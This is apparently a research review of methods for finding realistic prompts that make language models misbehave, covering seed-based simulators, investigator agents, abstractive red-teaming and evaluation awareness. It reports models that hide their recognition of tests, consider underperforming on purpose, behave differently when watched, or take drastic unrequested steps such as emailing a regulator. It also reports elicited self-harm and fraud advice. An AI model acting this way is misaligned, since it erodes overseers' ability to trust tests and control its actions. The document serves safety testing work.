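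Liang and colleagues require fluency, so a person could plausibly write their prompts. But each rewording came from a search for wording that fails, so 20.7% is not the rate at which users would see hallucinations. Sharma and colleagues say they are studying the worst case. Both rules also exclude many of the ways people naturally rephrase a question, such as leaving out a detail or adding one.

### Roger's two objections

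In the April 2025 proposal, Roger objected both to rules based on likelihood and to rules based on whether a prompt looks realistic. AI agents often read logs in which every line has a timestamp precise to the millisecond, an example that works against both kinds of rule.

A rule that accepts only likely inputs would reject real ones. Suppose a log has ten timestamps, and nobody could predict the last three digits of any of them. Those digits alone can take 10^30 combinations, so any particular log is extremely improbable, even though agents may often read similar logs. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a long log doesn't score badly just because of its length, but the unpredictable digits still raise its perplexity.

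Looking realistic is a poor test of whether a prompt is realistic, because all 10^30 versions of the log look equally ordinary. Roger wouldn't be shocked if some carefully chosen set of timestamps made a model behave in an evil way, since tiny, carefully chosen changes to images can fool image classifiers. A judge who saw that log would correctly say that it looks realistic, but couldn't know that someone had picked it from a vast number of logs that didn't cause the bad behavior.

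### Roger's seed method

Roger's solution is to limit how selective the search can be. It starts with a simulator, a model trained to imitate the inputs of benign users. Language models choose each token partly at random, but a number called a seed can fix those choices, so that each seed always produces the same input. Different seeds usually produce different inputs.

The tester estimates how many inputs the target model will receive after release, say a million, and runs the simulator with seeds 1 to 1,000,000. The tester may use only the resulting inputs. The simulator may well produce logs full of timestamps, but the tester can't choose the digits. If a failure needs one exact combination of digits out of 10^30, that combination almost certainly won't appear in those inputs.

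If the simulator is accurate, the pool is like a practice run of the deployment. Let *f* be the share of inputs that cause a failure. The chance that *N* inputs include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

and this is the same for the pool as for real use. With a million inputs and a failure that occurs once per million, the chance is about 63%. With a failure that occurs once per ten million, it is about 10%. Testers can therefore be unlucky and find something in their pool that real users won't encounter. They could guard against this by drawing several pools and seeing how often the failure turns up.

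The failures in the pool are hard to find because the seeds have no useful order. The input from seed 4,017 doesn't help a tester guess what seed 4,018 will produce, so the tester would have to generate all one million inputs and try each one on the target model.

Roger's answer is to use two seeds, one for the first half of the input and one for the second. Each seed can take 1,000 values, which still gives 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 possible inputs. But the tester can now read the 1,000 openings, or have a language model rank them, and continue only with the promising ones. Trying every ending for the best 20 openings takes 20,000 inputs, or 2% of the total.

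After splitting, the million inputs share only 1,000 openings, so a single pool can easily miss a failure that depends on an unusual opening. If one user in 10,000 would write a given opening, a million independent inputs would contain it about 100 times. The average is the same for the split pool, but it has roughly a 90% chance of not containing the opening at all and a 10% chance of containing it about 1,000 times. Drawing several pools would help here too.

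In the general version, the tester can change seeds at any point, such as when the simulator's text moves away from a promising direction. A list such as "seed 5, three tokens, seed 2" describes an input where the simulator writes three tokens using seed 5 and then continues with seed 2. The tester selects again with each change of seed, so inputs with longer lists should count as more cherry-picked.

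Roger suggests a rough way to score this. The tester writes the numbers in binary, puts a 2 between them, and reads the result as a base 3 number. The list 5, 3, 2 becomes 101 2 11 2 10, which equals 7,905 when read in base 3. The input then counts as one picked from a pool of about 7,900. Roger doesn't think the exact formula matters much. It is meant to give testers a common scale, so that they can compete to find the least cherry-picked input that makes a model misbehave.

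The method also extends to conversations, with the simulator writing the user's messages and the target model replying. Simulators for agents are harder to train because they must also produce the environment's responses to the agent's actions.

### Counting all the inputs that fail alike

Timestamps are an extreme case, but short, plain prompts can also be too improbable to judge one at a time. Roger gives an example using AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests. After seeing several of them, an older language model gave another request from the collection a probability of about 2^−30, or one in a billion. Imagine a service that receives nothing but requests of this kind, and receives 2^20 of them, which is about a million. The expected number of times that one particular request arrives is

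2^20 × 2^−30 = 2^−10 ≈ 0.001

Even if a tester finds that this single request breaks the model, and it looks exactly like the others in the collection, it would probably appear on only about one such service in a thousand.

But users don't have to send that exact request to get the same failure. Suppose that 4,096 (2^12) different wordings all cause it, and that each has a probability of 2^−30. The expected number of arrivals is now

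2^12 × 2^20 × 2^−30 = 2^2 = 4

and the chance that none of them arrives is only about 2%. If each wording draws the bad answer half the time, the service should expect about two bad answers. More generally, if *S* is the set of inputs that cause the same failure, the expected number of them among *N* inputs is

*N* × Σ p(*x*), summed over every *x* in *S*

The probability of the prompt the tester found is only one term in this sum, and usually a tiny one. The probability of the whole set is what matters for deployment.

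The set of logs that cause the same failure can vary greatly in size. Suppose a tester finds a log with ten timestamps that makes an agent delete files. If the failure depends on the exact milliseconds in all ten timestamps, it will essentially never happen again. If it happens whenever any timestamp ends in 000, about 1% of such logs will cause it. The log and its perplexity are the same in both cases.

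To tell these cases apart, the tester has to vary the prompt and see which versions still fail. The variations should be ones that users would make, in roughly the same proportions. Testers can also easily describe the set of failing prompts too broadly after seeing one failure. A tester who decides that the problem is "logs with timestamps" should try new logs of that kind and count only the share that fail. Rahn and colleagues' search over types of query is useful partly because it looks for such sets from the start.

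Roger's pool accounts for sets of wordings without anyone having to define them. If many wordings cause the same failure and are common enough together, the pool will probably include some of them.

### What the seed method assumes

Roger assumes that the simulator captures the distribution of user inputs perfectly, and calls this "somewhat unrealistic, but it's probably fine". Tests of existing simulators give reasons to doubt that it's fine.

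UserLM-8b is close to what Roger describes. Naous and colleagues trained it on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. It is a more demanding simulated user than an ordinary chatbot. As the assistant on maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real WildChat users. It sorted conversations by user behaviour, including how users made requests, gave background and reacted to answers, and measured how much the mix of behaviours differed. A score of 0 means the mixes are identical. For coding conversations, two groups of real users differed by 0.03. The best simulator differed from real users by 0.25, and UserLM-8b by 0.35,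 even though its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

The simulators missed some things that real users do, which would cause the seed method to overlook failures, and did things that real users rarely do, which would cause false alarms. Mehri and colleagues found that combining simulators with different weaknesses brought their behaviour closer to that of real users. But this test was easier than the job Roger has in mind, because each simulator was given the goal of a real user's conversation. Roger's simulator would also have to come up with the goals, and each would have to appear as often as it does in real use.

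Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found similar problems in customer service. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers dealing with the same AI agent. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Simulated customers were too cooperative and too much alike, gave all their information at the start, and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. If an agent behaves badly mainly when customers get angry, testing it with patient simulated customers will reveal few of its failures. The people in the study were paid to play customers, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more.

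These studies measure common behaviour, but the seed method is meant to find rare failures. A kind of conversation that occurs once in a million conversations would be expected to appear about 0.3 times in UserLM-8b's training data. The simulator would have to infer from other conversations that this kind exists and how common it is. A good average score is little evidence that it can.

The method also assumes that future users will resemble past ones, though this may be a smaller problem, at least over a few months. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old conversations with new OpenAI models to predict how often the models would misbehave. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They warn that the results may not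 hold if a new model can do very different things, since people would then use it differently.

Finally, Roger leaves attackers out, but real chat logs include them. *WildTeaming* found thousands of jailbreak tactics in such logs, and a simulator trained on the logs will learn to imitate some attackers too. If one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, a pool of a million contains about 1,000 attempts, and a search for bad behaviour will probably find those first. The tester would then report misuse as a failure with ordinary users.

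Removing attackers' messages from the training data is not simple. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared jailbreak attempts with normal conversations in several collections and found that they overlapped substantially on measures of complexity. The study identified jailbreak attempts by the toxicity of the messages, a crude test that would count a polite jailbreak as normal. A tester can instead leave the attackers' messages in and check the intent behind each failure the search finds. This means reading perhaps a few hundred prompts rather than the whole training set, though some will be hard to classify.

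## Searching for realistic prompts that cause failures

The simplest way to look for failures that ordinary users would encounter is to sample realistic queries at random, send them to the target model and have a judge read the replies. The queries can come from chat logs or from a simulator like the one in Roger's proposal. Nobody has picked them for their effect on the model, so a bad reply is good reason to expect similar ones after release.

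Finding rare failures with realistic prompts takes a very large sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

A random test also uses most of its queries on requests that are unlikely to cause failures. For example, asking a model to fix a spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about whether it ever encourages self-harm. A directed search starts with the queries that seem most likely to cause failures. But the more freely it selects queries, the less its results reflect what users send, so it matters a lot which queries the search can choose.

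### Training a model to write the prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called investigator agents, to take a description of a behaviour and write a prompt meant to draw it out of a target model. Many jailbreak searches start afresh for each harmful request, but an investigator can write prompts for a new behaviour straight away because it has been trained on many others.

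Because it is hard to work out which prompt would produce a given answer, the researchers started training with existing prompts, whose answers are easy to collect. They took prompts from a dataset such as WildChat, recorded the target model's answers, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its answer. After this stage, the investigator's prompts were on the right subject but often failed to produce the desired answer.

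In the second stage, the investigator writes several prompts for a desired answer. The researchers calculate the probability that the target model gives that answer after each prompt, and train the investigator to write prompts like those that make the answer more probable. Some of these runs settled on prompts that told the target model to repeat the desired answer. Such prompts work, but they reveal nothing of interest about the model. The third stage therefore repeats the second several times, with a penalty for prompts like those from earlier rounds.

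Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the desired answer, p for the target model's probabilities and g for the investigator's. The whole procedure tries to

maximise E[ log p(*y* | *x*) ] + β₁ E[ −log g(*x* | *y*) ] − β₂ E[ −log p(*x*) ]

The first term rewards prompts that cause failures, the second rewards the investigator for writing many different prompts, and the third penalises improbable text. β₁ and β₂ weight variety and fluency. The third term is the only explicit realism constraint, and it has the same weaknesses as a limit on perplexity.

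Many behaviours are easier to describe than to specify as an exact answer. For these, one model first writes an answer that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that would produce that answer. Searching for a prompt directly from the description worked much worse.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, and reported success rates of 85% for hallucinations and 81% for "aberrant behaviors" based on a psychiatric manual. These rates are the share of several thousand descriptions for which the best of 25 prompts worked, not how often users would encounter failures. The rates were already 82% and 76% after the first stage, before any training to make prompts more effective, so most of the success came from trying 25 prompts on the right subject.

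Some of the prompts are quite natural. To elicit the misconception that red capes anger bulls, the investigator asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke the bull, and the answer included the cape's colour. Someone reading about bullfighting might well ask that. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote as a bitten person who could feel the change beginning. The answer was that vampire saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA. Li and colleagues present both answers as hallucinations, but a person who wrote the second prompt would probably be playing a game and want the model to play along.

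Li and colleagues also checked whether attackers' messages in WildChat had helped the investigator in their jailbreak tests. They repeated the first stage with AI-written conversations in place of WildChat. The investigator still jailbroke Llama-3.1 8B on all 50 harmful requests, but when the researchers tried the same prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate fell from 26% to zero.

### The propensity bound

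Investigators can also learn through reinforcement, with a judge's score for each answer as the reward. This only works if some prompts score better than others. Suppose even a promising prompt produces the behaviour only once in 10,000 answers, and the investigator tries 64 prompts before each update. In more than 99% of updates, every prompt scores zero and the investigator can't learn which ones came close, a problem researchers call sparse reward.

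Transluce, a non-profit research lab, proposed a remedy in 2025. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the lab obtains a smoother reward by sampling answers from a separate helper model, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target model does. In a later test, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues used a copy of the target model with weakened refusals as the helper (*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, 2026). The reward has to correct for the fact that the target model didn't write these answers.

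The correction follows from a short calculation. Let p(*y*) be the target model's probability of giving answer *y* to a certain prompt, q(*y*) the helper's probability of giving it, and S(*y*) the judge's score for how strongly *y* shows the behaviour. A positive number λ sets how much the score counts. The quantity of interest is

log E_p[ e^(λS) ]

where E_p is the average over the target model's answers. It rises if bad answers become more likely or more extreme. The same average can use the helper's answers, provided that each one has the weight p/q:

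log E_p[ e^(λS) ] = log E_q[ (p/q) e^(λS) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

log E_p[ e^(λS) ] ≥ E_q[ λS + log p − log q ]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. To estimate it, the researchers sample answers from the helper, calculate λS + log p − log q for each, and take the average.

The first term rewards bad answers. The second rewards answers that the target model might plausibly have given, so an investigator gains little from a prompt that makes only the helper misbehave. The third rewards variety. If the helper spreads its probability over many different bad answers, q is small for each and −log q is large. Any single long answer, like any single wording of a prompt, is extremely improbable, but many bad answers together can have a substantial probability.

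A simplified case shows how this helps. Suppose every answer is either bad (S = 1) or fine (S = 0), and let *r* be the chance that the target model gives a bad one. Then E_p[ e^(λS) ] equals 1 + *r*(e^λ − 1), so a bound of B means that

*r* ≥ (e^B − 1) / (e^λ − 1)

An ideal helper would give only bad answers, in the same proportions as the target model's own bad answers. For each of these answers, p = *r*q, so every sample would score λ + log *r*. With λ = 12, a prompt that draws a bad answer once in 10,000 tries scores 2.8, which implies that *r* is at least 1 in 10,700. One that does so once in a million tries scores −1.8. If the researchers sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the target model, they would almost certainly see no bad answers to either, but they can tell immediately from the bound that the first prompt is better.

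Real helpers aren't ideal, and if a helper's bad answers differ from those the target model would give, the bound is lower and less informative about *r*. It is still a valid lower bound if the judge's scores are correct and the researchers sample enough answers to estimate the average well.

### What these searches found

Transluce trained investigators to write realistic prompts in natural language for several open models, including Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to a profile of the lab on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, the investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking Qwen what to do, and Qwen recommended self-injury. A developer would want to know about that reply even if it were very rare.

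The bound doesn't show how rare the behaviour is, because it describes the answers to a prompt and leaves out the chance that anyone sends that prompt. Schwettmann says the method learns which situations may bring out a behaviour but doesn't estimate how likely those situations are in the real world. To estimate that, developers need real user data or a good simulator.

Burzyński and colleagues found that the bound's success also depends on what else the investigator is learning. They used it to train investigators to elicit prohibited technical help from two open models. An investigator trained on eight such behaviours at once had success rates of 60% and 63% on 39 others, compared with 7% and 56% for training directly against the target model. But for single behaviours that had resisted thousands of earlier attempts, the bound produced almost no successes in 11 of 12 settings.

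The investigator was itself a safety-trained model, and it often kept refusing to write the prompts. Removing those refusals helped in only one of three further runs. Training on several behaviours may work better because the investigator learns things from the easier ones that it needs for the harder ones. These were tests of jailbreaks, so they provide evidence about how well the reward works but little about ordinary users.

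*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) searches for failures without training an investigator. It builds on BLOOM, an automated auditor that invents scenarios for a given behaviour, plays the user and scores the conversation. BLOOM doesn't adapt to the target model, so BLOOM-WILT lets it read earlier conversations with their scores and change its strategy. BLOOM-WILT also steers the target model's answers towards the behaviour. For each token, it mixes the model's normal probabilities with those the model gives when instructed to show the behaviour, and excludes tokens whose normal probability is too low. Across four small models and eight behaviours, BLOOM-WILT beat BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations.

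One of the largest gains in *BLOOM-WILT* was in getting Qwen3.5-4B to encourage self-harm. The average score for how strongly the behaviour appeared rose from 51%, when BLOOM kept the best of several tries, to 100%. Changing the user's messages alone raised it to 66%, while steering the model's answers alone raised it to 99.5%, so most of the improvement came from selecting among answers the model could have written. Token by token, the steered answers were about as probable as the model's normal ones, but a model has an enormous number of equally probable answers, and most may be harmless. Developers can study a steered answer or train against it, but they can't treat 100% as the rate at which users would receive such answers. Skapars and Manino also concede that some of the scenarios are contrived.

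*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later catalogue from Transluce, gives more information about how often failures occur. It collects over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six recent open models. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about the ethics of an overcrowded lifeboat, and Inkling responded to a question about cleaning grout with a sexual proposition. The researchers grouped similar prompts and sampled many more answers to measure how often each behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others consistently. These rates apply only to the prompts tested, so a developer would still need to know how often people send such prompts to estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

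The wording of the grout question is suspicious because the user has spent three hours "on my hands and knees" and is "getting so dirty". A tired person might write that, but an automated search for prompts that get sexual replies would also tend to favor it over a plain question about grout. Asking the plain question would show whether the reply depends on this wording.

### Searching over kinds of query

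Rahn and colleagues search over types of query because a failure may depend on a prompt's exact wording. The propensity bound doesn't remove that risk, because it accounts for many different bad answers to one prompt but not for different wordings of that prompt.

Abstractive red-teaming describes each type of query with a list of short statements, called a category. One category might contain queries that ask about a red object and include a spelling mistake, such as a question about how much "monee" a fire engine costs. A category scores well only if many of its queries draw bad answers, not just one with a lucky wording.

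The search uses four specially trained models:

- The category generator writes descriptions of categories.
- The query generator writes queries that fit a description.
- The scoring model gives each answer a violation score for how badly it breaks a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist."
- The filter measures how openly a query asks for the bad behaviour.

To train the two generators, Rahn and colleagues gathered 1.4 million queries from public datasets. About 85% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of chats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed ten attributes of each query, such as its topic, tone and format, and the researchers combined these into categories of one to four attributes. The category generator learned to produce categories about as often as they occur in the data, and the query generator learned to write queries like the real ones in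 each category.

The scoring model learned from comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers ranging from good to bad, and GPT-4.1-Mini decided which of two query-answer pairs broke the principle more seriously. The model then learned scores *s* for which

chance that A is judged worse than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

An answer that scores 2.2 points higher than another therefore has about a 90% chance of being judged the worse of the two. A category's score is the average over 16 queries, with one answer to each.

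Without the filter, the search often finds users who are plainly trying to make the model misbehave. In one search for abusive answers, the winning category was instructions to be rude and aggressive, with profanity in Spanish. GPT-4.1-Mini followed them and insulted the user. The filter gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too openly for bad behaviour, however bad the answer is. The researchers can set the limit anywhere between allowing malicious requests and allowing only innocent ones.

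### The two search methods

Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category generator. The generator proposes categories in pairs, the query generator writes queries for each, and the scoring model scores the target model's answers. Training then makes the better category in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Rahn and colleagues judged the final categories by their average score, but during training they based each category's reward on its worst answer, because this led to better final averages.

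The query generator doesn't change during the search, so it doesn't learn special wordings that cause failures, and its queries continue to look like those in the data. The category generator can still drift towards very specific descriptions, some with ten or more attributes, and the queries become more alike as it does.

The other method, query-category iteration, doesn't train anything during the search:

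1. Draw 240 random categories, write one query for each, and keep the five queries with the worst answers.
2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet read those five queries, answers and scores and name five attributes that the queries share. These form a new category.
3. Write 240 more queries. Most come from categories that use some or all of the five attributes, and the rest from new random categories.
4. Keep the five queries with the worst answers found so far, and return to step 2.

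Using only some of the attributes helps separate those that cause the failure from those that just happen to appear with it. If Paris matters and the request for a numbered list doesn't, queries about Paris without a list will also score highly. Each run tends to settle quickly on one kind of query, so the researchers did 15 runs in parallel and kept the best category found in any of them.

### Results

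Rahn and colleagues looked for failures in seven models, using 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They made numerical comparisons on four of the models, using all 12 principles for Llama-3.1-8B and four principles each for Gemma3-12B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-Mini. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model. Random sampling drew 6,400 categories directly from the category generator, used 16 queries on each, and kept the worst categories.

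Some of the average scores are below. A higher score means worse answers, and scores for different principles aren't comparable.

| Target model | Behaviour | Random sampling | Category-level reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Support for unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |
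| Qwen3-30B | Abuse of the user | −0.39 | 9.14 | 2.30 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Support for illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Advocating AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |

Reinforcement learning and query-category iteration both beat random sampling in all 24 combinations of model and principle. The smallest gain was 2.2 points, for query-category iteration on unethical behaviour. Reinforcement learning found a worse category than query-category iteration did in 19 of the 24 combinations, but query-category iteration usually got good results with fewer queries.

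The researchers left the filter off in these comparisons to keep the evaluation simple, so the results include categories in which the user asks for the bad behaviour, such as the Spanish profanity one. The searches are clearly better than random sampling at finding bad answers, but the numbers don't measure how much better they are at finding bad answers to innocent questions. The evidence for that is the list of failures found with the filter on.

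One category asked Claude Opus 4.1 for ten short business ideas in the grey market for cars, meaning legal trade outside official channels. The answers included winding back odometers, staging accidents for insurance money and forging vehicle documents. Another category asked GPT-4.1-Mini for a list of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. Some answers recommended an improvised blade or a homemade lockpick, while others suggested mental resilience and trustworthy relationships.

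The failures often depended on a combination of attributes. Rahn and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. They suspect models pick up accidental links like this when developers train them on separate datasets for different kinds of task. Testers who write prompts by hand would be unlikely to think of such a combination.

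### From a category to a number of failures

Suppose one query in 100,000 falls into a category where 30% of the model's answers are violations. A service that receives 10 million queries will get about 100 from this category and give about 30 violating answers.

A random test of 100,000 queries would include, on average, one query from the category and 0.3 bad answers, so it would have about a 74% chance of finding no bad answers. Once a tester has found the category, a test of 16 queries from it would have only a 0.3% chance of missing the problem. Finding the category may take 102,400 queries, which is about 1% of the 10 million.

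The 30% in this example is close to a rate the researchers measured. They found that 29% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers in the Paris category described migrants as a problem. But the category was narrower than "questions about the drawbacks of Paris". Its queries were in Russian and asked for a certain number of points, based on the arguments of tourists who had suffered from these problems. The researchers also tried about 20 variations that each changed one attribute, such as the language or the city, and all of them lowered the rate.

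The share of traffic, one in 100,000, is an assumption. Neither search method accounts for how common a category is, so it can make the wrong choice. Suppose dropping one attribute makes the category ten times as common but cuts the violation rate from 30% to 6%. The broader category would produce 60 bad answers in 10 million queries, twice as many as the narrower one, but the search would select the narrower one because its average score is higher. To find out which problem will affect more users, developers have to estimate how common each category is. In a set of 1.4 million queries, a category with a share of one in 100,000 would appear about 14 times, enough for a rough estimate.

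### Reasons to doubt the results

If the scoring model wrongly gives high scores to a certain kind of harmless answer, the search will tend to find such answers. Chowdhury and colleagues had this problem with *WeirdChat*, where their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. They had people label the examples that the search found, and rewrote the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the labels. Rahn and colleagues trained their scoring model on comparisons made by AI models. One of these models, GPT-4.1-Mini, was also a target model, so it may have been lenient towards answers like its own.

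The data may also be out of date, since the public datasets are from 2024 or earlier and people's use of AI has changed a great deal since then. Failures on subjects that people have only recently started asking about would be hard to find. A company with recent logs could retrain both generators on them, but outside researchers usually have to rely on public data. Rahn and colleagues also kept only the first message of each conversation, so their search can't find failures that develop over a long exchange or that occur when an agent is in the middle of a job.

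Finally, some of the violations aren't very serious. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, it often wrote about a childhood in China. This breaks the principle that the assistant shouldn't imply that it has a life history, but someone who asks for such an essay may well want it in the first person. Thirty essays like that in 10 million queries would matter far less than thirty answers encouraging self-harm. The violation scores can't be used to rank the two, because each principle has its own scoring model and scale.

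## Measuring whether a test looks like real use

Many of the searches described so far send the target model a single question. Tests of AI agents run much longer. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and the surroundings, and it may have to invent emails, files and error messages for dozens of turns. Any of these can reveal to the target that it is being tested. A model's recognition that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness, and it matters because the model may then behave differently than it would with a real user.

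A model that behaves better in tests will seem safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to take covert actions. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, its early 2026 model, the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions. Most other results hardly changed.

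Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because the model may guess wrongly what the test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could recognise a safety test and conclude that it should follow every instruction, when it should have refused. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B refused about 75% of requests after reasoning that the user was testing its boundaries, but only about 45% after reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions.

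An artificial scenario can mislead testers even if the model doesn't suspect a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary audits with more realistic versions. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when the scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, behaved worse in the realistic audits. It refused harmful requests that the ordinary audits stated openly, but went along with harm that the realistic audits placed inside routine work.

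It isn't clear how much of this is due to awareness, since the requests in the realistic audits were also different. Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness had little effect on how open models answered benchmark questions. But awareness can make a test useless even when its effect is unknown. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

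### Awareness stated in the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can search it for remarks about being in a test. The judge has to ignore reactions to facts within the scenario. Suppose a model is told, as part of the scenario, that models scoring above 50% won't be released, and it considers scoring lower on purpose. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model has realized the scenario is invented.

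Even a correct count of how often a model mentions being tested can be hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted every mention of a possible test, including hypothetical ones, and noted that models often went on to treat the situation as real. Their auditor could also rewind a conversation and try again, and often did so when the target model became suspicious. The researchers therefore calculated the rate using only the last attempt, as an average across attempts, and by counting a mention in any attempt. If the model mentions a test on the first of two attempts but not on the second, these rates are 0%, 50% and 100%.

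The bigger problem is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured both stated awareness and the ability to recognise its tests in three Claude models. Anthropic published the results:

| Model | Mentions being in a test | Picks the test from a pair of conversations | Recognises a single conversation as a test |
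|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Of the three models, Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests when asked, but it stated that awareness least often. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the rate of stated awareness may fall because a model recognises fewer tests or because it mentions fewer of those it recognises. Asking the model afterwards doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it may recognise the test only when asked.

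Testers also face this ambiguity when they watch a model change during training. OpenAI tracks "metagaming", or reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario's story, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In one test that gave the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of capability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded. The company also found models using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking on them, which a judge that looks only for talk of tests could miss.

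Testers who revise scenarios so that a model says less often that it is being tested may end up selecting scenarios where the model notices the test but doesn't say so. Anthropic hand-edited the scenarios in Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to make target models mention tests less often. It expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Researchers have tried to use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognises a test without saying so, but such methods are hard to check without knowing when the model recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention being tested in its reasoning. On one set of exam questions, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers, while the reasoning mentioned a test question in only 17%. The team then tried three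 kinds of method for predicting the sign from the model's internal activity, and none worked reliably.

The sign is an imperfect label, though. In one set of agent scenarios, it appeared in 0.2% of the trained model's answers, while the original model had mentioned being under evaluation in 13.5% of its answers. The trained model may have recognised some of those tests without producing the sign.

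### A realism score given afterwards

Testers can also give a judge the finished transcript and ask how real it looks. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a scale from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Souly and colleagues instead put the conversation back into the target model's context and asked the model whether it had been in a test.

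Asking a model whether an interaction is a test can show that it recognises tests its reasoning never mentions. But the question tells the model that a test is possible, which it might not have considered while working. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat awareness that a model states unprompted as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and recognition when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

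Tests can look very different from real use. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with its transcripts from traditional tests and from deployment simulation. Deployment simulation replays real conversations and has a model write the next answer. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each transcript as real or a test. Two other monitors searched GPT-5.2's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and the other for metagaming.

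| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

In the tests for cheating, the detector recognised every transcript as a test, while the model said it was in an alignment test in about one in 80. Someone who looked only at what the model said would have thought these tests fairly realistic.

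The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A score near 100% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 could recognise a carefully disguised test.

The design of deployment simulation also helps explain why it matched real traffic so closely. Each simulated transcript began with a real conversation, and GPT-5.2 wrote both the original last answer and the new one. Only that answer could differ, so the detector had few differences to detect. The result is good evidence that replaying conversations adds few signs of a test, but it doesn't show that an auditor could invent an equally realistic conversation.

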